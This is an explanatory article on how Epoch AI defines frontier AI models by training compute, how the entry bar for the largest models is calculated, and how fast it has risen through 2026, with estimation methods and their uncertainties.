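# The training compute needed to rank among the ten largest AI models

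## What makes a model one of the ten largest?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare the scale of models because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and because outsiders can often estimate it even when a company publishes little about the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, keeps the largest public database of such estimates. It labels a model "frontier" if, when it came out, it ranked among the largest models to date by training compute. The cutoff was the top ten from 2024 until the summer of 2026, and has been the top five since then.

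To rank among the ten largest, a new model must use more training compute than the current tenth-largest model. This threshold rises as developers build larger models. GPT-3 was the largest model when OpenAI released it in May 2020. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed over 30 models with more than 30 times its training compute.

### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with fractions. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, whereas training compute is a total, so a slow cluster of chips can reach the same figure as a fast one by running for longer. Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and doesn't adjust for numerical precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers.

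For language models there is a shortcut. A model of this kind consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backward from the error to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes two calculations, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values inside the network. Each takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so together they add 4. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, used this method. It left out attention, the step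 that relates tokens to one another, because attention typically took less than 10% of the total compute.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient test because Meta published all the numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) gives the same figure, which covers pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's definition of training compute also includes fine-tuning, so the formula slightly underestimates the total.

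The other common method uses hardware data, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that speed the chips achieved. Epoch AI applied both methods to the older Llama 2 70B. Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, while the first method gives 8.4 × 10^23. The estimates differ by about 9%, which is very good agreement for this kind of work. Most developers publish far less information than Meta did.

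"Largest" here refers to training compute, and a ranking by parameters would look different. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 1/50 as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. But it trained on 36 trillion tokens, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts its compute at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/22 of Llama's. Parameter counts are an even worse guide to compute for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula includes only the active ones.

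### Three subsets of one database

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 "milestone" systems going back to 1952. That collection grew into Epoch AI's database, which held 3,731 models in late November 2026. Epoch AI gives a training compute figure for only 1,429 of them (38%), and a model without a figure cannot be ranked, however large it may be.

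Epoch AI marks out three overlapping subsets:

- **Notable models** matter for some reason other than sheer size, or cost a lot to train. Epoch AI accepts any one of several grounds: over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result, historical significance, or a training cost above $1 million (or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, if that is more). Its staff can also add models at their discretion. The Epoch AI FAQ still has an older figure of 1,000 citations.
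- **Frontier models** qualify by their rank in training compute at release.
- **Large-scale models** used more than 10^23 FLOP, a fixed number that also appears in some AI regulation.

GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, belongs to all three sets, but the frontier and large-scale sets diverge over time. As the field grows, more models exceed a fixed threshold. Epoch AI found only two models above 10^23 FLOP released in 2020, but over 40 released in 2023. A top ten always contains ten models, so the compute needed to enter it changes instead.

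### How the ranking works

When a new model comes out, the top-ten rule works like this:

1. Sort all models released so far by training compute, largest first.
2. Find the tenth. Its compute is the entry bar.
3. Compare the newcomer with the bar. If the newcomer used more, it is a frontier model.
4. Add the newcomer to the list, whether or not it qualified, and find the new tenth for the next comparison.

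A model that is in the top ten when it comes out keeps that label permanently, even if later models push it down to fiftieth place.

This example applies the rule to an invented sequence of seven releases, using a top three instead of a top ten. Compute is in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Release | Compute | Bar it faces | Frontier? | Bar afterwards | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | none | yes | none | 2 |
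| B | 5 | none | yes | none | 5 |
| C | 3 | none | yes | 2 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 2 | yes | 3 | 5 |
| E | 2.5 | 3 | no | 3 | 5 |
| F | 20 | 3 | yes | 4 | 20 |
| G | 4.5 | 4 | yes | 4.5 | 20 |

Six of the seven models qualify, although only F, B and G are in the top three at the end. Model E used more compute than A but does not qualify because it was released later.

The bar in the table never falls, whatever the order of releases. If a new model is smaller than the tenth-largest, the tenth stays where it is. If it is larger, the old tenth drops to eleventh and is replaced by either the new model or the old ninth, both of which are at least as large. Withdrawing a model from service doesn't lower the bar either, because the model still counts as released.

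The same argument limits how fast the bar can climb. One release, however enormous, can lift it no higher than the old ninth place.

A model's frontier status can change later if Epoch AI revises an estimate or adds a model it had missed. Suppose it lowers its estimate for D from 4 units to 2.2. The top three after D's release are then B, C and D, the bar is 2.2, and E, at 2.5, becomes a frontier model even though its own estimate hasn't changed. Or suppose instead that Epoch AI adds a missed model of 6 units, released just before D. The top three after F are then 20, 6 and 5, so the bar for G is 5 and G is no longer a frontier model. Adding a missed model can only raise the past bar, while revising an estimate can raise or lower it.

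Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models to its database within days of release, but less prominent ones can take months. The top-ten threshold for the most recent period is therefore always somewhat provisional, even apart from errors in the compute estimates.

### The bar, the record and the trend line

People may mean any of three quantities when they talk about the growth of "frontier" compute. The entry bar is the compute of the tenth-largest model so far. The record is the compute of the largest model, which in May 2024 was Google's Gemini Ultra, estimated by Epoch AI at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The trend line is a straight line fitted through all the models that qualified, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and its slope gives a growth factor per year. For example, the line for language models in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard rises fivefold a year.

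The bar and the record grow at the same rate as long as the ratio between them stays constant. Suppose the record is 100 and the bar is 20. If they are 400 and 80 a year later, both have quadrupled, and a line through the qualifying models should have about the same slope. If they are 400 and 40, the record has quadrupled while the bar has only doubled, so the record has gone from 5 times the bar to 10 times.

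In the invented sequence, Model F quadruples the record but raises the bar by only a third. Model G then raises the bar by an eighth without changing the record. In general, a single very large model can raise the record, while the bar rises mainly when many large models are trained, even if none of them sets a record.

The trend line responds to both, but slowly, because it averages over years of releases. It keeps rising through a year in which nobody sets a record. It also tends to run above the entry bar, because every model in it had to clear the bar when it was released. Estimating the current bar from the trend line would therefore probably give too high a number.

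Outliers are the main reason not to rely on the record alone. Sevilla and colleagues advised against fitting trends to record-setting models because a few very expensive projects dominate the records. Their example was AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from Google DeepMind. These used so much compute for their time that including them made the trend in records after 2015 look noticeably slower. Epoch AI later found that the two systems distort even a trend fitted through the top ten.

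### From a statistical cut-off to a rank

The rule has changed twice. In the 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues compared each model with others published within two years of it. They took the logarithm of each model's compute and selected the models at least 0.76 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean. If the logarithms followed a bell curve, this would select roughly the top 22%. They chose 0.76 to match the unusually large models they had first picked out by eye. They called these models "large-scale", a name that Epoch AI now uses for all models above 10^23 FLOP.

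A cut-off set 0.76 standard deviations above the mean log of training compute depends on the whole field, including its small models. Suppose the mean base-10 logarithm in some window is 22 and the standard deviation is 1. The cut-off is then 10^22.76, or about 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP. If someone adds a batch of small academic models to the database, and the mean drops to 21.5 and the standard deviation rises to 1.2, the cut-off falls to about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than half its earlier value, even though the largest models haven't changed.

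In its May 2024 article on compute growth, Epoch AI replaced this with the running top ten. It called the new definition simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute, and closer to what its researchers intuitively meant by a frontier model. The second reason is the strongest, because adding even a thousand small models to the database would not change the compute needed to rank in the top ten. Measured growth was noticeably faster under the new definition than under the old one. A 2023 analysis by Lohn selected models by how close they came to the previous record. In the same article, Epoch AI considered that method more sensitive to outliers, as one would expect of a rule that depends on a single model.

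In late November 2026, Epoch AI's documentation defined frontier models as those "in the top 5 by training compute as of their release date", and its FAQ and download page used the same number. The earlier number was ten. The overview in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) still used "top 10" in June 2026, as did the FAQ in late July, but the FAQ had changed to "top 5" by early October. Anyone who finds both numbers is most likely comparing text from before and after that summer.

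In the documentation's changelog for 2 May 2025, Epoch AI noted that it had clarified the inclusion criterion for frontier models, but did not say how. This clarification did not introduce the top-five criterion, because the FAQ still had "top 10" in September 2025.

Under the new rule, Epoch AI counts a model as frontier only if it was among the five largest, rather than the ten largest, at its release. The ranking otherwise works as before. Epoch AI had already found in 2024 that the top five and the top ten give nearly the same growth rate.

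## How fast has the bar risen?

The bar for entering the top ten rose about 35-million-fold in the ten years to the end of 2024, from roughly 6 × 10^17 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or an average of 5.7x a year. These levels are calculated by ranking the models in Epoch AI's table of notable models. Most published growth rates instead describe the trend line through the qualifying models, and range from 3.3x to 5.3x a year depending on the period, the definition and the shape of the line.

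### The trend line up to May 2024

Later figures build on the May 2024 article in which Epoch AI introduced the top-ten rule. Epoch AI's researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's training compute against its release date. A slope of 0.724 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, for example, means that training compute grows by a factor of 10^0.724, or 5.3, each year.

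The estimated growth rate from 2010 to May 2024 is 5.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. The researchers calculated the interval by bootstrapping. They drew a new sample of the same size from their list of models, allowing repeats, refitted the line, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how much the slope varied. The interval shows how much the result depends on which models are in the list. It doesn't cover errors that many of the compute estimates share, or the possibility that a single straight line is the wrong shape.

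The shape turned out to matter more than the sample. The researchers also tried a line that bends once, at whatever date fits best, and a line that can jump at that date as well. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra parameters. Both alternatives beat the single line in every bootstrap sample, with a break around 2018. The growth rate after the break depended on the shape and on whether the data included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the two Go-playing systems:

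| Growth a year after the break (90% interval) | Line with a bend | Line with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| With the two AlphaGo systems | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |
| Without them | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |

Epoch AI summarized recent growth as 4.2x but warned that the figure was sensitive to these choices. Its article gives 3.3x as the best fit when the AlphaGo systems are included, although the line with a jump scores slightly better on the same data in the article's appendix.

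### Why two Go programs matter so much

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero date from 2017, just before the break. In the 2024 data, they used far more compute than other models of the time. Most of that compute went to generating the simulated games they learned from.

High points at the end of the first segment make that segment steeper and the second one flatter, because they raise the point where the two meet. Suppose the second segment rises from 10^21 FLOP in 2018 to 10^25 in 2024, which is four orders of magnitude in six years, or 4.6x a year. If two outliers pull the starting point up to 10^21.7, the rise shrinks to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the growth rate to 3.5x a year, even though the models after 2018 haven't changed. The effect is smaller for a line that can jump, because its second segment doesn't have to start where the first one ends.

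Epoch AI still excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as outliers in its analysis of January 2025 data. It has since lowered its compute estimates for both considerably, perhaps because it no longer counts the simulated games. Its table of notable models, which runs to September 2025, lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20. Google's translation system GNMT had used about ten times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero a year earlier. On these figures neither Go program is an outlier, so there is now little reason to use the 3.3x rate.

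### Was there a slowdown?

Epoch AI attributes the break to a "compute overhang" in early deep learning, though it is not confident in this explanation. Until about 2018, experiments were small relative to the hardware that already existed, so developers could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. Beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get.

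*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already found slower growth after about 2017. It used Epoch AI's data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent datasets would be. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* explains the slowdown differently, saying that large models were expensive to train and run, returns were diminishing, and demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. The brief appeared in December 2023, the same month as Google's Gemini Ultra. The training compute record rose tenfold over the next 19 months, which counts against a lasting fall in demand.

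### Other cut-offs and definitions

The choice of ten makes little difference to the growth rate. Epoch AI repeated the 2010–2024 fit for every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 and got rates between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. Using the older statistical cut-off instead has a much larger effect, lowering the rate to 3.7x a year (3.4x to 4.0x) on the same data. With that older definition and the data available in 2022, Epoch AI's researchers had found growth of only 2.3x a year for 2016 to 2022.

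The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but much of this was catching up, because language models started far below the overall frontier. They reached it around mid-2020, when GPT-3 came out, and growth among the ten largest language models then slowed to about 5.0x a year (90% interval 3.1x to 7.3x).

### Checking the rate against later models

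Epoch AI also tested its recommended range of 4x to 5x a year by extrapolating from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020). At 4x a year, the largest model would reach 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023. At 5x, it would reach 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimates for the actual models at those dates, 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, both fall between the two projections.

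This test is weaker than it looks because the growth rates come from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 to December 2023 gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the notable-model rate and 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the frontier rate. The frontier estimate is about five times Gemini Ultra's training compute.

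Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a better test because it came out after the analysis. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from Gemini Ultra, released 19 months earlier, would put the record at 4.5 × 10^26 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP by then. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within that range, although this is only one model.

### The current figure of 5x a year

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, a total increase of about 10,000-fold, according to the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard. An Epoch AI summary of key findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the annual rate.

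The 5x rate is for language models in the top five since 2020, whereas the 4.2x rate is for all kinds of AI model in the top ten since about 2018, so the higher figure doesn't mean that growth has sped up. The closest earlier figure is the 5.0x that Epoch AI found in 2024 for the largest language models, and that rate has hardly changed.

Growth factors convert to doubling times with a short formula, where g is the factor per year:

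doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Small differences in doubling time add up over several years:

| Growth a year | What it describes | Doubling time | Growth over eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x | Top ten after 2018, with AlphaGo | 7.0 months | 14,000-fold |
| 4.2x | Top ten after 2018, without AlphaGo | 5.8 months | 97,000-fold |
| 5.0x | Top-five language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 390,000-fold |
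| 5.3x | Top ten, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.0 months | 620,000-fold |

The doubling times for growth of 4.2x and 5.3x per year differ by less than a month, but after eight years the faster rate gives 6.4 times as much compute as the slower one.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI also fitted separate lines to the three main factors behind the growth in frontier training compute since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, training time 1.53x and chip speed 1.41x.

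The three factors multiply, so each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Among the top five models, more chips account for 48%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading systems have grown to more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

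The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. The figures differ because developers disclose different details for different models. Among models with all three numbers, the product grew 4.3x a year. Developers may also have kept their chips busier, by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had data on this for only 22 models and left it out of the shares.

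Longer training runs can't add to compute growth forever. A developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms, so beyond a certain length, a run does worse than a shorter one that starts later. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects frontier language models to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 4.2x a year to about 2.7x.

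If training runs stop getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster to keep the compute used in the largest runs growing 4x or 5x a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, so the largest runs would need a growing share of the world's chips.

### The level of the bar, year by year

The calculations below find the bar by ranking the training compute estimates in Epoch AI's table of notable models. They leave out models made mainly by fine-tuning or further training an earlier one, such as Google's Minerva. They also leave out Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta previewed in April 2025 but had not released.

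| Date | Entry bar (FLOP) | Rise during the year | Record (FLOP) | Record ÷ bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 6.0 × 10^17 | – | 3.0 × 10^20 | 500 |
| End of 2015 | 7.0 × 10^18 | 12x | 3.8 × 10^20 | 54 |
| End of 2016 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 4.3x | 6.6 × 10^21 | 220 |
| End of 2017 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 11x | 6.6 × 10^21 | 19 |
| End of 2018 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 1.3x | 8.7 × 10^21 | 20 |
| End of 2019 | 9.0 × 10^21 | 20x | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 |
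| End of 2020 | 2.1 × 10^22 | 2.3x | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| End of 2021 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5.2x | 1.0 × 10^24 | 9 |
| End of 2022 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.4x | 2.6 × 10^24 | 7 |
| End of 2023 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 7.0x | 5.0 × 10^25 | 19 |
| End of 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.1x | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 |
| September 2025 | 2.7 × 10^25 | – | 5.0 × 10^26 | 19 |

The choice of which models to include affects the bar only modestly. Counting the fine-tuned models would raise the bar at the end of 2022 to 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and counting Behemoth would raise the last figure to 3.0 × 10^25. A bigger limitation is that the table covers only notable models with a compute estimate, so the true bar may have been higher.

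The bar has risen much less steadily than the trend line. It barely moved in 2018 and then rose twentyfold in 2019, so it is a poor guide to whether growth slowed around 2018. If the series is split at the end of 2018, growth appears to speed up, from 5.2x a year before the split to 6.0x a year from then to the end of 2024. If it is split one year later, growth appears to slow, from 6.8x to 4.7x.

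The record was usually around ten to twenty times the bar. That fits Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which found that only about three notable models in a typical year used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The gap shrank to an unusually small factor of 2.4 at the end of 2024, because nobody had released a model with a higher estimate than Gemini Ultra's for a year and several companies had trained models nearly as large. In 2025, Grok 3 and Grok 4 raised the record tenfold, while the bar rose by less than a third.

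### From 2025 to mid-2026

In a second list, for mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP and gave numerical estimates for 25 of them. Ranking those 25 puts the bar at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, where GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2 tie. The table of notable models gives the same bar.

By June 2025 the bar on this list was 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP with Behemoth and 3.4 × 10^25 without it. In the table of notable models, the bar for the same month was only 2.5 to 2.7 × 10^25. Most of the difference is because the table omits two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the list includes with speculative estimates. A top-five rule would have put the bar at 5.0 × 10^25, with or without Behemoth.

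On the list, the bar rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 in six months. Six months is too short to establish a growth rate, because the rise has varied a lot even from year to year. Two late additions to the list also changed the June figure by a fifth or more.

*Power & grid demand*, a page on an anonymous data-centre website, reproduces Epoch AI's estimates for the eight largest notable models as of mid-2026. The eighth was trained with about 10^25.6, or 4 × 10^25, FLOP, so the tenth can't have used much more. These figures are second-hand and rounded, but if they are right, the bar among models with estimates had at most about doubled since the end of 2024. Growth of 5x a year would have multiplied it by 11 over the same period.

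Part of the reason may be that companies changed how they train their models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points to new methods of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned to predict text. These methods let OpenAI get better results from a smaller training run, and GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the compute budget. Missing estimates for newer models probably lower the 2026 figure too.

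## How well is the present bar known?

Outsiders know the bar for mid-2025 to within a factor of about two, and the bar for December 2026 less precisely. Some of this uncertainty comes from errors in individual estimates, but more comes from models that have no estimate.

### Estimates from hardware and cost

Epoch AI prefers to calculate training compute from a model's size and the amount of training data, but most large developers no longer publish those numbers. It can use the hardware method instead. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

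Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, falls when chips wait for memory or for data from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of its database documentation, puts it at 30% to 50% for typical large training runs. That range alone would put the example between 2.3 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company had also said only that training took "months", which could mean 60 to 120 days, the range would widen to 1.6 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

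A model's compute figure also depends on the number format used in training. Many AI chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for this, so an 8-bit training run can count for up to twice the FLOP of a 16-bit run on the same chips for the same time.

When a developer reveals only what a model cost, Epoch AI can convert the cost into chip time using rental prices, as it did for Mistral Large. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it relied on comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. From these, Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and it listed the model at 3.4 × 10^25.

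Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the tenth-largest released model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, so its estimated training compute sets the bar. If it used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Grok-2 would take tenth place and the bar would be 3.0 × 10^25. If it used 1.0 × 10^26, the bar would be 3.6 × 10^25. This ninefold uncertainty about the model's compute moves the bar by only 20%, because several other models have estimates close to the bar.

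### Estimates from test scores

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of some language models from their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute was known. For each model it was estimating, it then read off the compute that matched the model's score on each curve and took the median.

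To test the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24. Five of the seven estimates were too high, but seven models are too few to establish a bias, and all of them came from developers that publish a good deal about their training.

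Epoch AI didn't use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models do extra computation while answering a question, which can raise their scores without additional training, so the usual relationship between scores and training compute may not hold. Epoch AI also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, because training methods had improved since the release of the models on which the curves are based. A newer model needs less compute to reach the same score, so the curves would overestimate its training compute.

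An error shared by several estimates is more serious than an error in one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both rank above the mid-2025 bar, and their compute estimates are based on benchmarks. If both estimates were 2.2 times too high, the bar would fall from 3.4 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three confidence labels. Each label stands for a 90% interval, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces examples of the evidence behind it:

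| Label | True value probably within | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | A technical paper gives the number of chips and the training time |
| Likely | 10x either way | A detailed leak, or the size of a known data centre |
| Speculative | about 30x either way | The compute of models with similar abilities |

The top of a "speculative" interval is nearly 1,000 times the bottom. *Estimation* gives the example of GPT-4, which the label, taken literally, would put between about 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The bottom of that range is only about twice GPT-3's compute, so the range is surely too wide. Labels can overstate the uncertainty in compute partly because each describes the most uncertain of three values: compute, parameter count and dataset size.

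Random errors in the compute estimates also tend to raise the visible bar slightly, because a model is more likely to appear in the top ten if its compute is overestimated than if it is underestimated. Missing models tend to lower it.

### How missing models change the bar

Suppose a list is missing *k* models that each used more compute than the model in place 10 − *k* on the list. The true top ten is then the *k* missing models and the first 10 − *k* listed ones. The smallest of these is the model in place 10 − *k* on the list, so its compute is the true bar.

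On the mid-2025 list, without the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, this gives:

| Missing models | True bar if all of them exceed it (FLOP) | Listed model that sets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GLM-4-Plus |
| 4 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4o |
| 5 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Gemini Ultra or Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 7 | 6.4 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5 |
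| 8 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 |

Adding five missing models to the list would raise the bar by about half. Adding eight would more than quadruple it, because the models at the top of the list differ widely in training compute.

Epoch AI judged eight models to be above 10^25 FLOP without giving a figure. They are OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3. The evidence that they passed 10^25 FLOP doesn't show that they passed the bar, which was over three times higher. For example, Epoch AI based its judgment of the video models Sora and Veo on their developers' computing resources and on the fact that they outperformed Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

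The case is better for o1 and o3. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, each used at least 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, including the base model's training, enough to raise the bar to 3.6 × 10^25. A bar of 5 × 10^25 for June 2025 is plausible, but 1.5 × 10^26 would require all eight models to have used more compute than Claude Opus 4.

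Missing estimates can also make the bar seem to stall. Suppose companies had released ten models of 10^26 FLOP each after June 2025. If Epoch AI could estimate the compute of all ten, the visible bar would rise from 3.4 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If it could estimate only two, the visible bar would rise to just 3.6 × 10^25, and if it could estimate none, the visible bar wouldn't move.

### Disclosure in December 2026

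OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute in 2020, and Meta published Llama 3.1 405B's in 2024. But Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no company-reported figures for the leading models on her timeline. Almost all of those from the past year lacked even a rough outside estimate. Half of all notable models have no compute figure, and most of those are frontier models.

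In a longer article for Our World in Data, *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler and colleagues, 2026), Ritchie and two colleagues argue that companies already have these numbers and could publish them immediately. Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell how much of AI's recent progress came from more compute and how much from better methods.

Anthropic partly disclosed its training compute on 4 December 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some used considerably less.

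An upper limit isn't enough to rank a model. A Claude model that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be well above the visible bar, while one that used 2 × 10^25 would be below it. The statement also doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks the company's Mythos and Fable models may have done so.

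Still, the disclosure suggests that missing data is not the only reason the bar's growth seems to have slowed. If the bar had grown 5x a year from the end of 2024, it would have reached about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2026. Ten models would have to use at least that much compute, but most of the year's models from one of the leading developers used less than a quarter of it. The true bar is therefore probably well below the old trend. A level between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP seems most plausible, though the evidence doesn't rule out a higher one.

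The record is uncertain for the same reason. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had grown 5x a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either no company had released a model that large, or one had and outsiders couldn't estimate its compute.

### Compute stocks and spending

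Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a company owns or rents more easily than how much it uses for one model. Total AI computing capacity worldwide has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI also publishes estimates of how much compute each leading developer uses.

These figures can show whether a training run was possible, but not whether it happened. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, built for Anthropic and Amazon in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, it could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, or four times Grok 4's training compute. In just over four days, it could perform 10^26 FLOP, which is more than most of the 2026 Claude models used.

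Companies use their chips to serve customers, run experiments and train several models, so a company's chip count doesn't show how much compute it used to train any one model. Spending figures have the same limitation. The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion, but Anthropic and Amazon can use it for many models over several years.

Nesov's own estimates illustrate the problem. He had guessed, partly from prices and hardware, that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using 8-bit numbers. After Anthropic's disclosure, he halved his guess for the hardware used and assumed 16-bit numbers instead. Together, these changes cut his FLOP estimate to about a quarter of the original.

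### Pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's pretraining loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, examined the losses of 13 models. OpenAI had measured each model's loss on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after the trend changed in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

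Better data and algorithms also lower the loss, so the loss alone doesn't show how much training compute grew. Suppose the loss fell as much as one would expect from ten times the compute. If more efficient training accounts for a factor of three, actual compute grew only 3.3-fold. If it accounts for the whole factor of ten, compute didn't grow at all.

One rival interpretation gives compute a large role. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, the user gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research and computing capacity it had accumulated in the meantime. Even if this is right, the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

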